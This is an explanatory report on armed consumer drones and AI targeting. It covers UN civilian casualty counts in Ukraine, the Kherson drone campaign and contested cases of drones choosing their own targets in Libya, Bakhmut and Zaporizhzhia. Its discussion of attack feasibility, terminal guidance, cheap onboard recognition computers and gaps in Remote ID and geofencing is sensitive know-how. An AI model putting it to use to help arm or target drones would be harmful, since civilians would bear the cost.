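# Weaponised consumer drones and AI: how feasible attacks are now, and whether civilian deaths will bring regulation

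## What is a weaponised consumer drone, and what does AI add to it?

A weaponised consumer drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that anyone can buy without a military licence and that someone has turned into a weapon. Most are quadcopters, with four rotors, a battery, a camera and a radio link to a pilot on the ground. Armies, insurgent groups and drug cartels use them, and police in several countries have arrested people who were planning to. Some now also carry a small computer that can steer them or recognise objects in the camera image without a pilot.

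### The aircraft and who makes it

Consumer drones can be cheap. DroneXL's *Best DJI Drone*, a buyer's guide updated in August 2026, lists models from $179, the price of the Neo. The Neo weighs 135 grams, hovers by itself, follows its owner around while filming and lands in the owner's hand, according to Digital Camera World's *These are probably the best cheap drones to get started with*. Its successor starts at $319, or £209 in Britain, according to Achanta's *DJI Neo 2 review*.

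DJI, the Chinese company behind both, has around 70 per cent of the world's consumer drone market, according to an estimate in *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Lowy Institute in Australia. Its share appears to be even higher in the United States. University researchers working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, used radio sensors to pick up the identity signals that drones broadcast in flight, and Unmanned Airspace reports that DJI had made more than 96 per cent of the drones they detected. That figure leaves out home-built drones and many FPV drones, which broadcast no signal for the sensors to pick up (DroneXL, 2026).

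The omission matters because first-person-view (FPV) drones do most of the killing in Ukraine. The pilot of an FPV drone steers by live video from its camera, watching through goggles or on a screen. Hobbyists race these drones. Ukrainian workshops assemble them from parts on open sale, and made 4 million in 2025 with another 7 million expected in 2026, according to Stodder (2026), in *The Drone Threat to America's Cities*. By comparison, Stodder reports that about 837,000 drones of all kinds are registered in the United States. American firms that want to compete with DJI also depend on parts from China, according to The Next Web.

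The same drone can suit a wedding photographer and an infantry platoon, largely because both want a steady camera in the air, a view of what lies behind the next building, controls that a beginner can learn quickly, and a price low enough that they can afford to lose one. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes Ukrainian units flying DJI's Mavic camera drones straight from the shop. The units also use one type of first-person-view (FPV) drone as a scout, a radio relay or a weapon, depending on what they attach to it. Dan DeBree of Texas A&M University calls the result the "democratization of air power" in Texas A&M Stories' *Weaponized commercial drones are creating new challenges for national security efforts* (2026).

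This overlap makes it hard for regulators to separate civilian drones from military ones. In July 2026 the American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), asked for comments on banning the import and sale of foreign "military-grade" drones. Its list of candidates included drones that fly in swarms, carry thermal cameras or laser scanners, can spray pesticide, or weigh 55 pounds or more. Farmers, surveyors and rescue teams buy many of these. Soldiers in Ukraine have armed plain camera quadcopters since early in the war, but those drones have none of the listed features.

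### Four levels of control

The term "AI drone" is imprecise. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often say "autonomous" when they mean only that nobody is on board, and Kate Bondar, an expert there, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Engineers use finer scales, such as one DeBree describes that runs from Level 0 (full manual control) to Level 5 (software completes the mission and avoids obstacles without help). Four levels are enough to describe who decides what a drone attacks.

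| Level of control | Everyday example | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pilot flies throughout | A hobbyist racing a drone through goggles | Everything: the route, the target and the moment of attack |
| 2. Software holds a course | A camera drone that hovers in place when its owner lets go of the controls | Where the drone goes and everything it does there |
| 3. Terminal guidance | A camera that keeps its focus on a face the photographer has selected | Which particular object or person to strike |
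| 4. Autonomous target selection | A weeding robot that tells weeds from crops and kills the weeds | Whether, when and where to launch, and what kinds of thing count as targets |

The first two levels don't need AI that can recognise objects. Software at the second level uses measurements of position and movement, and it works the same way whatever the aircraft is flying over. It makes the aircraft much easier for a beginner to fly, but the pilot still has to find the target and stay in contact with the aircraft until the end.

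Terminal guidance removes the last of those requirements. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps heading for that object even if interference cuts the link. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* plays down the novelty, saying that any decent camera has had comparable focus tracking for years. The follow-me mode on a cheap consumer drone is similar, in that a person picks the subject and software tracks it.

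Even modest software can make strikes much more likely to succeed. According to CSIS, 10 to 20 per cent of strikes succeed without this kind of guidance and 70 to 80 per cent succeed with it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells AI vision modules for FPV drones at roughly $70 each, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's success rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent. The two accounts are suspiciously similar, and neither comes from an independent trial. Azhnyuk was describing preliminary results from a customer, and CSIS drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. The exact size of the improvement is therefore less certain than its existence, which is easy to believe because hand-flown attacks often fail when the drone loses its link in the final seconds.

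At the fourth level, the software picks the target. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls such a system an autonomous weapon, defined as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. These weapons remain rare. The Cipher Brief reports that most military systems have an operator in charge or at least supervising, and use software for guidance, navigation under jamming or collision avoidance.

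Drones that choose their own targets are still rare, but there are now reports of them killing people. According to *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier, after being sent towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) reports that a Russian drone picked its own target and killed three people, and that Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in its wreckage. CSIS judged in 2025 that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but if the manufacturer's account is right, the Bakhmut test had already happened.

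Even at this level, people decide a great deal. In a September 2026 test, a Swedish drone with NATO backing chose its own target and struck it, but a person had settled where it could attack. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the drone relied on a map that a human had drawn.

The boundary between the third and fourth levels is also less clear than it looks in a table. CSIS describes recognition software that can identify equipment and lock on to it from about a kilometre away in combat. If a pilot approves every target the software proposes, the weapon counts as terminal guidance because the pilot has formally made each choice, but the pilot may have exercised little judgement.

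The software still recognises targets only crudely. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that it can tell a tank from a human being, but that nobody had solved telling apart a Russian and a Ukrainian soldier, "or even a soldier and a civilian". This gives an army that intends to obey the laws of war a strong reason to keep a person at the controls, but it doesn't hinder someone who wants to kill civilians. Much of the disagreement over how dangerous these drones already are arises because writers have different users in mind.

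### Cheap computers, and three kinds of safeguard

A drone has to carry the computer that runs its AI software, because it needs that software most when its link to the outside has gone. The software doesn't depend on the large AI models behind chatbots, which run in distant data centres. Onboard computing became affordable because the smartphone industry drove down the price of small cameras, sensors and low-power chips. Developers then learned to fit their software to this hardware. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms were building on free, open-source programs and training small models on small sets of images, so that the models could run on inexpensive chips.

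Remote ID, one of three safeguards that come up repeatedly in arguments about what to do, is a signal by which a drone in flight broadcasts its identity and position. The North Carolina transport department's *Remote Identification Requirements* compares it to a digital licence plate. FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones* says it helps police find the control station when a drone is flying dangerously or where it should not be. But it only identifies people who comply, and Atlantic Council's *Don't wait for a disaster to develop strong US counter-drone capabilities* adds that officials can hardly enforce the rule at scale.

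Geofencing is software that either stops a drone from entering restricted areas or warns its pilot about them, depending largely on the manufacturer. DJI announced in November 2025 that it would stop blocking entry worldwide and rely on warnings. Paterson and Khalil take this as proof that a rule can achieve little when it depends on a company's cooperation.

Counter-drone systems detect, track or stop drones already in the air. Paterson and Khalil write that these systems are cheap compared with ordinary air defence, but each protects only a small area and needs constant monitoring, so a government has to choose which places to cover.

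### Two claims

Two claims recur in the public debate about these drones. The first is that people can already kill civilians with drones that carry consumer-grade AI, meaning software and small computers on open sale. Choussat (2026) argues a strong version of this in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, saying that today's drones can navigate indoors, track people and carry something lethal, so attackers who are willing to kill indiscriminately have little left to wait for. The second claim, mostly expressed as a fear, is that governments will regulate such drones only after they have killed civilians. Velicovich, in an opinion piece for Fox News, asks whether the United States will take the threat seriously before a drone kills an American at home "or only in response to tragedy", and the title of an Atlantic Council publication raises the same worry.

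Both claims are too vague to test as they stand. Taken literally, the first is almost trivial, because a drone flown by hand can kill civilians without AI. A version worth testing would specify what the software adds, and for whom.

What is feasible depends on the attacker. A state has factories, trained units, somewhere to test and a steady supply of parts. An insurgent army has some of these. Islamic State turned shop-bought quadcopters into weapons while it was fighting as an army, and Hezbollah built its drone programme with Iranian support. A person acting alone has none of them and also has to avoid the police. Paterson and Khalil conclude that domestic extremists will not be able to reproduce what armies do on the battlefield, and that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, places to test and specialist knowledge. They also warn that the war in Ukraine has shown how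 far people can modify commercial drones with ordinary components and open software. DeBree is more worried. He thinks that arming a basic drone is not very difficult for an individual, and sees the technology spreading quickly to cartels and domestic terrorists. Both views can be right if a lone attacker would find the AI harder than the drone.

"Regulation" is just as broad a term. It can mean product rules, such as Remote ID or the FCC's restrictions on foreign models, or police powers, such as the Safer Skies Act of December 2025, which lets more American police forces act against drones. It can also mean export controls, such as those China has used to stop sales of key drone components to Ukraine, or a treaty, which for autonomous weapons has meant talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Some of these are much harder to achieve than others. One legislature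 can pass a police power in a session, but the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block agreement.

On the broadest reading, the second claim is already false, because the United States had Remote ID and the Safer Skies Act while Velicovich was still writing about the first such killing on American soil as a future event. Narrower readings could still be true. Perhaps governments will not restrict the AI itself, or agree on a treaty, until many civilians have died. Deaths might also be necessary for regulation without being enough to bring it about. A rule that came before any deaths is evidence against their being necessary, and deaths that no rule followed are evidence against their being enough. It also matters who dies, since a government may respond quickly to a killing in its own capital and hardly at all to hundreds in another country's war.

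## How many civilians have small armed drones killed in wars?

Islamic State was the first armed group to use shop-bought quadcopters as weapons on a large scale. Its pilots dropped small explosives on Iraqi troops during the battle for the city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and they dropped explosives in Syria too. Hamas used small drones at the start of its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, mainly against observation posts along the Gaza border, but gunmen did most of the killing that day. In both cases the drones supported fighters on the ground, and there is no reliable public count of the civilians the drones killed.

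The UN has kept far better records in Ukraine, where small drones killed roughly 1,600 civilians between the start of 2024 and October 2026. In most of these attacks, a pilot was watching live video from the drone.

### The record in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine publishes monthly counts of civilian casualties by weapon, most recently in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). One category is short-range drones, which the mission's special bulletin *Deadly Drones* (2025) defines as small remote-controlled aircraft that operate within about 30 kilometres of the pilot. The mission puts the larger attack drones that Russia sends against distant cities in a separate category, together with missiles.

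The UN's "short-range" category is the closest official match to "consumer" drones, though not an exact one. It covers shop-bought camera quadcopters, FPV drones built in workshops, and any small drones that arms factories build for soldiers. The mission doesn't publish separate figures for each type.

The annual figures come from the mission's press release *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). Those for the first half of 2026 come from Farge's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports the mission's figures for July 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reports those for August, and EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026) reports those for September. "Casualties" means people killed or injured.

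| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured | Casualties | Share of civilian casualties from all weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 1,754 | 16% |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 3,865 | 26% |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 2,855 | 30% |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 821 | 27% |
| August 2026 | – | – | about 820 | 30% |
| September 2026 | – | – | 562 | 23% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 448 | 19% |

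The deaths in the table add up to 1,400. This excludes August and September 2026, for which the table gives only a combined figure for deaths and injuries. If one in seven of those casualties died, as in the first half of the year, the total is about 1,600. Deaths in 2022 and 2023, when these attacks were much less common, would add a little more.

Short-range drones caused around 8 per cent of the civilian deaths the UN has verified in Ukraine since the full-scale invasion. The total had reached at least 16,431 by the end of June 2026, according to the UN mission's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Most of the drone deaths are recent. The monthly number rose from 52 in February 2026 (UN Ukraine, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — February 2026*, 2026) to 89 in June (OHCHR, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026*, 2026) and 111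 in July, the worst month so far.

The fall in October probably has little to do with technology. The monitoring mission recorded no casualties from attacks in Kherson region during a temporary ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from the city of Kherson. The mission suggests that this may partly explain why the region's casualties were lower than in earlier months. Long-range weapons and glide bombs also caused a larger share of October's total casualties, which would have lowered the drones' share even if drones had caused as many casualties as before.

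Small drones mostly kill people one or two at a time, and their toll has grown so large because pilots attack so often. The drones carry little explosive, and about six people survive with injuries for every one who dies. The worst attack described in *Deadly Drones* hit a bus taking employees to a mining plant in Marhanets in April 2025, killing ten people and injuring 57. Bombs that struck a school in Komyshuvakha on 2 November 2026 killed 72 people, according to Ukrainian authorities cited in *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). That is slightly more than short-range drones killed in the whole of October.

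The civilian toll also grew as the supply of drones did. Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought thousands of FPV drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. These figures cover only Ukraine's purchases, and Russian attacks caused most of the casualties, but the monitors describe rising production and use on both sides of the front. They also note that the drones' reach beyond the front grew from around 10 kilometres to around 30 within a year, which put many more towns within range.

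### How the monitors count, and whom they miss

For *Deadly Drones*, the mission examined 3,030 casualties (395 deaths and 2,635 injuries) between February 2022 and April 2025. Its staff visited Kherson city, Zolochiv in Kharkiv region and other places near the front. They interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical workers and local officials, and checked these accounts against public material. With the Center for Information Resilience, a group that investigates conflicts using open sources, they also identified where more than 100 Russian drone videos were filmed.

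The mission counts a casualty only after verifying it, so its published figures are minimums and tend to rise later. Its total for the first half of 2026 and its first figures for each month from July through October add up to 2,905 civilians killed by all weapons, but its October report gives 2,957 for the same ten months. The mission had evidently confirmed about 50 more deaths in the meantime.

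The largest gap is on the Russian side of the front, where the monitors have no access. They still verified 61 deaths and 282 injuries from short-range drones in occupied territory up to April 2025, 11 per cent of all casualties from these weapons. Many of the victims lived in the cities of Horlivka and Donetsk, and some were travelling in ordinary cars and buses. The monitors had no Ukrainian drone footage to examine because nobody had made any public. They could verify very little inside Russia, where the authorities did not consistently say which weapon had caused a casualty.

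Civilian deaths missing from the monitoring mission's figures could noticeably change the split between the two sides, but they are unlikely to reverse it. For October 2026, the mission verified 12 civilian deaths from all weapons in occupied territory and 360 in government-controlled Ukraine. Russian authorities claimed at least 90 in occupied territory and another 59 in Russia. If all the Russian claims were accurate, the overall toll would be considerably higher than the published one, but more than twice as many civilians would still have died in government-controlled Ukraine as in occupied territory and Russia combined.

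Deaths that drones cause indirectly are even harder to find. The monitors heard of villages that no longer received bread because drones kept attacking the delivery lorries, and of medical staff who could not reach pregnant women or evacuate people with disabilities. Someone who dies of an untreated illness in such a village has arguably died because of drones, but is unlikely to appear in a list of people wounded or killed by weapons.

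### The findings on Kherson

More than half of the casualties in the mission's bulletin occurred in Kherson region, in southern Ukraine, where the Dnipro river forms the front line. A second UN body, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, has investigated the attacks there as possible crimes. The UN Human Rights Council set up the commission in March 2022, and it published its findings on Kherson in *They are hunting us* (2025).

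The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area. It examined more than 300 public videos of attacks, established the locations of 124, and read over 600 Telegram posts. In some cases its investigators identified and interviewed the person attacked in a video. They also collected death certificates and medical reports.

They found that Russian units on the far bank had been attacking civilians systematically since July 2024, in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. The units mostly used civilian drones "that are widely commercially available", which they had modified to drop explosives and could reuse. Less often, they used drones that explode on impact. This is the best official evidence that consumer drones, not just small drones in general, have killed civilians in large numbers.

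The Commission reported almost 150 deaths, a figure it took from Ukrainian officials. The prosecutor general's office had counted 146 people killed and 1,405 injured in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. The mission's own count for the whole region was 179 killed and 1,481 injured from February 2022 to April 2025. The periods and areas differ, but the counts are close enough to make the official figure credible.

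The Commission concluded that each deliberate attack on a civilian was a war crime. It also found that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on the population. It inferred that the killings were widespread from the number of victims and the length of riverbank affected, and that they were systematic because the same methods were used repeatedly for ten months. Because such a campaign takes planning and resources, it concluded that the units were carrying out an organisational policy. It further found that the main purpose was to spread terror, and that posting videos of the victims was a separate war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity.

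In May 2025 the Commission said that the attacks might amount to forcible transfer, which means driving people from their homes, and by October it had concluded that they did. UN News (2025) reported that the area under investigation had by then grown to more than 300 kilometres of riverbank across three regions. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), the later report drew on 247 incidents with a confirmed location and interviews with 226 people, and the findings of crimes against humanity by drone concerned only short-range drones.

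The Commission's findings are not court rulings. Russia does not recognise the Commission and answered none of its questions about drones. Farge notes that both sides deny targeting civilians. The Commission also looked into Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in the same province, but could not confirm them because Russia did not cooperate.

Telegram channels have published hundreds of the attack videos, along with maps of a "red zone" where any moving vehicle is declared a target. The two UN bodies differ on whether the evidence shows who runs these channels. The Commission concluded that the military units responsible, or people close to them, appeared to run them. The monitoring mission wrote at about the same time that it had not been able to verify who ran them or whether the threats reflected official policy. It judged the attacks "consistent with a policy of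 systematic targeting", but did not say that such a policy existed. The finding that pilots deliberately attacked civilians doesn't depend on who posted the videos, because the footage came from the drones' own cameras and shows people in civilian clothes in good daylight.

### Other wars, and totals that mix different drones

Drones may have killed even more civilians in Sudan, but the published totals don't show how many of those drones were small. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said his office had linked over 1,000 civilian deaths there to drone strikes in the first five months of 2026 (Milli Chronicle, 2026). Alsaidi (2026), in *Armed drones pose growing threat to civilians worldwide*, an article for Syria's state news agency, cites an Australian broadcaster's account of later UN data. According to that account, 2,230 civilians had died in Sudan by late November, and drones had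 killed nearly three-quarters of them.

Drones killed an estimated 1,650 people in Sudan in eleven months, about as many as short-range drones killed in Ukraine in almost three years. But the comparison is a poor guide to the danger from consumer drones, because both sides in Sudan fly large military drones, which can carry much heavier weapons than a quadcopter. The totals don't separate deaths caused by these from deaths caused by consumer drones.

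Global statistics have the same problem. Alsaidi cites a rise of around 4,000 per cent in drone attacks worldwide between 2020 and 2024, but this figure is for attacks rather than deaths and covers drones of every size. Alsaidi also mentions that Iran launched more than 6,700 missiles and drones towards the Gulf states between February and May 2026. It is reasonable to include such weapons as evidence that "drones" in general are a growing threat, but they have almost nothing in common with the drones that the public can buy.

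No count as detailed as the Ukrainian one is available for Myanmar, Haiti or Colombia, but individual attacks show who is using small drones there. Myanmar's resistance groups built drone units from commercial and home-made aircraft after the 2021 coup, and the army later did the same. In August 2024, a drone attack killed dozens of Rohingya civilians trying to flee to Bangladesh. Witnesses blamed a rebel force, the Arakan Army, which denied responsibility. In July 2024, a grenade dropped from a drone killed a ten-year-old boy in south-western Colombia, and the authorities blamed a faction of former FARC guerrillas. Haiti's government has been using explosive drones against gangs, and one of its strikes in September 2025 killed at least eight children in the capital.

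Faine Greenwood, a researcher who has followed small drones in Ukraine since 2022, is trying to fill this gap. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a public, map-based database of small-drone attacks on civilians worldwide, compiled from open sources. Greenwood believes that such attacks have become "exponentially more common since early 2024", partly because fighters in Ukraine have published so many videos and so much advice, and partly because some of them have begun to share their expertise with armed groups elsewhere. The Global Protection Cluster's *Civilian Protection in 2026* (2026), produced by aid agencies, also names armed drones among the trends that endanger civilians across several crises.

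Unlike the UN figures, the database leaves out large military drones and covers many wars. But it is an open-source catalogue of examples, so it can't reliably be turned into a death toll. It can include only attacks that someone has made public. Russian channels post their own footage almost daily, whereas an attack in a part of Sudan or Myanmar with no working internet may leave no public trace. The map therefore tends to reflect where people film and publish attacks as well as where the killings happen. Better reporting could also explain some of the growth since 2024, but the UN's verified numbers rise steeply over the same period, so the increase is real at least in Ukraine.

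### How many of the drones had a human pilot?

Nobody has published the percentage of civilian drone casualties caused by human-piloted drones. UN monitors record which weapon hit a person but have no regular way of establishing how it was guided. Their published findings still strongly suggest human pilots. The UN mission's *Deadly Drones* reports that most attacks causing civilian casualties involved FPV drones, whose cameras let the operator select a particular target. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine describes videos it sampled in which a remote pilot watches through the camera, chooses a target and releases the explosive.

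The way pilots flew the drones also fits this. They searched wide areas and then closed in on a moving car, in some cases apparently the first one they saw. A 68-year-old man near Kherson told the mission that he got out of his car when he noticed a drone following it, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his empty hands. The operator then dropped an explosive on him.

The victims' sex is a weaker clue. Men made up about two-thirds of drone casualties, compared with 50 to 55 per cent of casualties from other weapons in Kherson region. The mission suggests that operators may assume men are soldiers. Another possible explanation is that men spend more time outdoors or driving near the front, but that should expose them to shelling as well.

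The mission notes that a few short-range drones have no camera and follow a route that someone has programmed in advance, so they need neither a pilot in the ordinary sense nor AI. Terminal guidance, where software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, is harder to rule out. Survivors can't tell whether it was used, and it has spread since the UN bodies did their most detailed work in 2025. Attackers' videos can only come from drones with cameras, so the sample favours piloted attacks.

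A person therefore probably chose the target in nearly all of these roughly 1,600 deaths, and software probably helped steer the drone in an unknown minority of them. Reported killings in which a drone's own software chose the victim are still so few that people argue over each one.

Killing on this scale did not require AI. The clearest evidence is the Commission's finding that pilots using mostly commercial drones had killed almost 150 people in the Kherson campaign by early 2025. The pilots could see their victims well enough to recognise them as civilians, so better recognition software would not have saved those people. The pilots also had an army's support, so their attacks don't show that a person acting alone could do the same. But a ban only on weapons that select their own targets, even if every government obeyed it, would have prevented very few of the deaths that the UN has counted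 in Ukraine.

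## Has a drone's own software chosen a target and killed people?

Drones have probably killed people after their own software chose the target, although the known deaths are few and the evidence for each is incomplete. In the best-documented case, a Russian drone killed three civilians beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that ten of his company's drones killed Russian soldiers in 2024 without anyone choosing the victims. The evidence is weakest for the most famous case, which took place in Libya in 2020.

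### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

In March 2020 the forces of Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, broke out of the capital, Tripoli, and drove back the army of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts described the retreat in a report a year later. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints the paragraphs of that report that people have argued about since.

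The panel wrote that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It resembles a consumer drone, but STM, a Turkish state-owned company, builds it as a weapon. The panel said these weapons had been set up to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

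The panel's claim was weaker than the suggestion in several publications in mid-2021 that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. The "or" in its report leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or the larger drones attacked the retreating soldiers, and a drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one that day. James Vincent wrote in The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, that the panel never stated outright that autonomous weapons had killed anyone without human supervision. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, read the report the same way in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021).

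Even the casualties are doubtful. Vincent took the panel to mean that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. But the panel's sentence with those words comes right after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to be about them, so the panel may have been describing the loss of missile launchers.

Experts interpreted the passage differently. Zak Kallenborn, one of the first writers to report on it, said the panel "heavily implies" the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." He also pointed out that the two sides had used long-range missiles and howitzers in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon.

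The Turkish side denied the story. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes the defence official Ismail Demir as saying that Turkey's armed forces had a clear procedure for issuing the final order, and notes that the panel kept its sources' names confidential. The EurAsian Times reported that, according to STM's chief executive, an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. Both men had an obvious interest in saying so. STM had advertised onboard algorithms for responding to targets, including people, but this doesn't contradict the denial, because a drone can recognise a person and still wait for an operator's approval.

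Some experts thought the story would not have been news even if it were true, because autonomous weapons already existed. Israel's Harpy, from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detects. On a broad definition, even a land mine is an autonomous weapon. Kallenborn thought the Kargu-2 was different because it appeared to use AI to recognise its targets. He said a child walking down a street doesn't emit radar signals, but recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

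The Libyan evidence can't settle whether the drones really worked without an operator. Nasu considered the argument about a first robot killing misguided, because what matters in law is whether commanders used a weapon that could tell soldiers from civilians and spare the wounded. That is a reasonable legal position, but the answer still matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the technology can already do. Witnesses on the ground can't provide it because, as Kallenborn explained, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". An investigator needs the drone's computer, a record of its radio signals or an honest account from the people who launched it.

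### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center and was close to the launch, described the Ukrainian test to New Scientist at a press event at the Ukrainian embassy in London. The magazine published his account in June 2026. The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

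Ten quadcopters flew to an area at the front, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found there. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The drones had no video feed or other link to their operators. Kokhanovskyy's company has run the trial only once, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

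Kokhanovskyy was well placed to know how the drones worked. He also sells drones and was speaking at a publicity event, so he had a reason to make them sound formidable. But he added that his company tried the product once and stopped, which does little to help sales. His claim that the software picked the targets is therefore believable, although he is the only source for it.

It is less certain that the drones killed anyone. An Ars Technica report, reposted on chat.macaw.me, says people inferred the deaths afterwards, when pilots sent separate drones to look at the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Soldiers were dying around Chasiv Yar from many causes in 2024, so the bodies would be much stronger evidence if someone had filmed the same ground just before the test. The published accounts don't mention any such footage or explain what the other drones in the test hit. In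 August 2026 Small Wars Journal was still qualifying its account with "if confirmed".

If the account is accurate, people had chosen the area and the time before launch, and had decided that anything in that area could be attacked. The software only had to find something to hit, not tell a Russian from a Ukrainian or a soldier from a civilian. Used this way, the drones were more like a minefield than a sniper, and they would presumably have attacked a civilian who had stayed behind.

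### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on the morning of 6 July 2026. That evening Holovne v Ukraini, a Ukrainian news site, reported two people dead and nine injured. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August, the New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators said the drone had been choosing its own target.

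Meduza's *NYT* (2026) details the newspaper's findings. The drones were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia makes in large numbers and that look rather like model aeroplanes. Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this attack and from other Molniya strikes on the city. They relied mainly on four findings, some of which are much better evidence than others about who chose the target.

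The drones had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. This almost rules out a pilot flying by live video. It also makes ordinary terminal guidance unlikely, because the pilot needs a video link to select a target. But the drones could still have been flying to a fixed point that somebody entered before launch. In that case, a person would have chosen the target, as with a cruise missile.

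The investigators also reported that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted any radio signals. This supports the evidence about the antennas and has the advantage of concerning the fatal flight itself. But like that evidence, it suggests that nobody was in contact with the drones without showing what they were doing on their own.

Investigators found a minicomputer in the wreckage, made by the American chip company Nvidia and sold for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia identified its product from the newspaper's photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the chips the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI, as the Norwegian news agency NTB reported in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner,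 mener Ukraina* (2026). A computer of this kind is powerful enough to let a drone recognise objects, but it has many other uses, so its presence does not prove that this drone used it that way.

The computer's data were not encrypted, and investigators said they could see images of the terrain and the kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. This is the only one of the four findings that directly supports the claim that the software was meant to choose a target, because a drone that only flies to a fixed point does not need a list of target types.

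It is also the hardest to check from outside. Nvidia could confirm the hardware from a photograph, but the description of the software comes from the Ukrainian side. Summaries of the investigation also differ on which drone the data came from. Meduza says the readable computer was in the drone that struck the city, whereas Tu.no reports that the data came from drones that had failed to explode, unlike the one that killed the three civilians. If Tu.no is right, investigators did not read the fatal drone's programming directly but made a sensible inference from similar drones on the same mission.

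The newspaper's published photographs don't show the wreckage of the fatal drone either. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other Molniyas that had stayed largely intact, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module inside each.

Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Ukraine has good reasons to publicise it, since it makes Russia look bad and draws attention to the Western electronics in Russian weapons. But officials probably did not invent the story after the deaths, because Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had already described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna, after an attack on another Ukrainian site. Internetua published his warning on 1 July, five days before the petrol station attack.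 Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets, so it has some reason not to portray the technology as uniquely evil.

Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, but there may have been earlier ones. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an earlier Russian model, the V2U, attacking groups of people, including at markets. An AI system wrote that summary, and it gives no number of deaths, so it is not enough to establish an earlier case.

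### What the software decided, and what people decided

The operators appear to have made most of the decisions in Zaporizhzhia. They chose the city, the time of the attack and, according to The Insider, the petrol station. They or their developers also decided what kinds of object the drone should look for. The software was then supposed to find one at the station, apparently a propane tank, and steer the drone into it.

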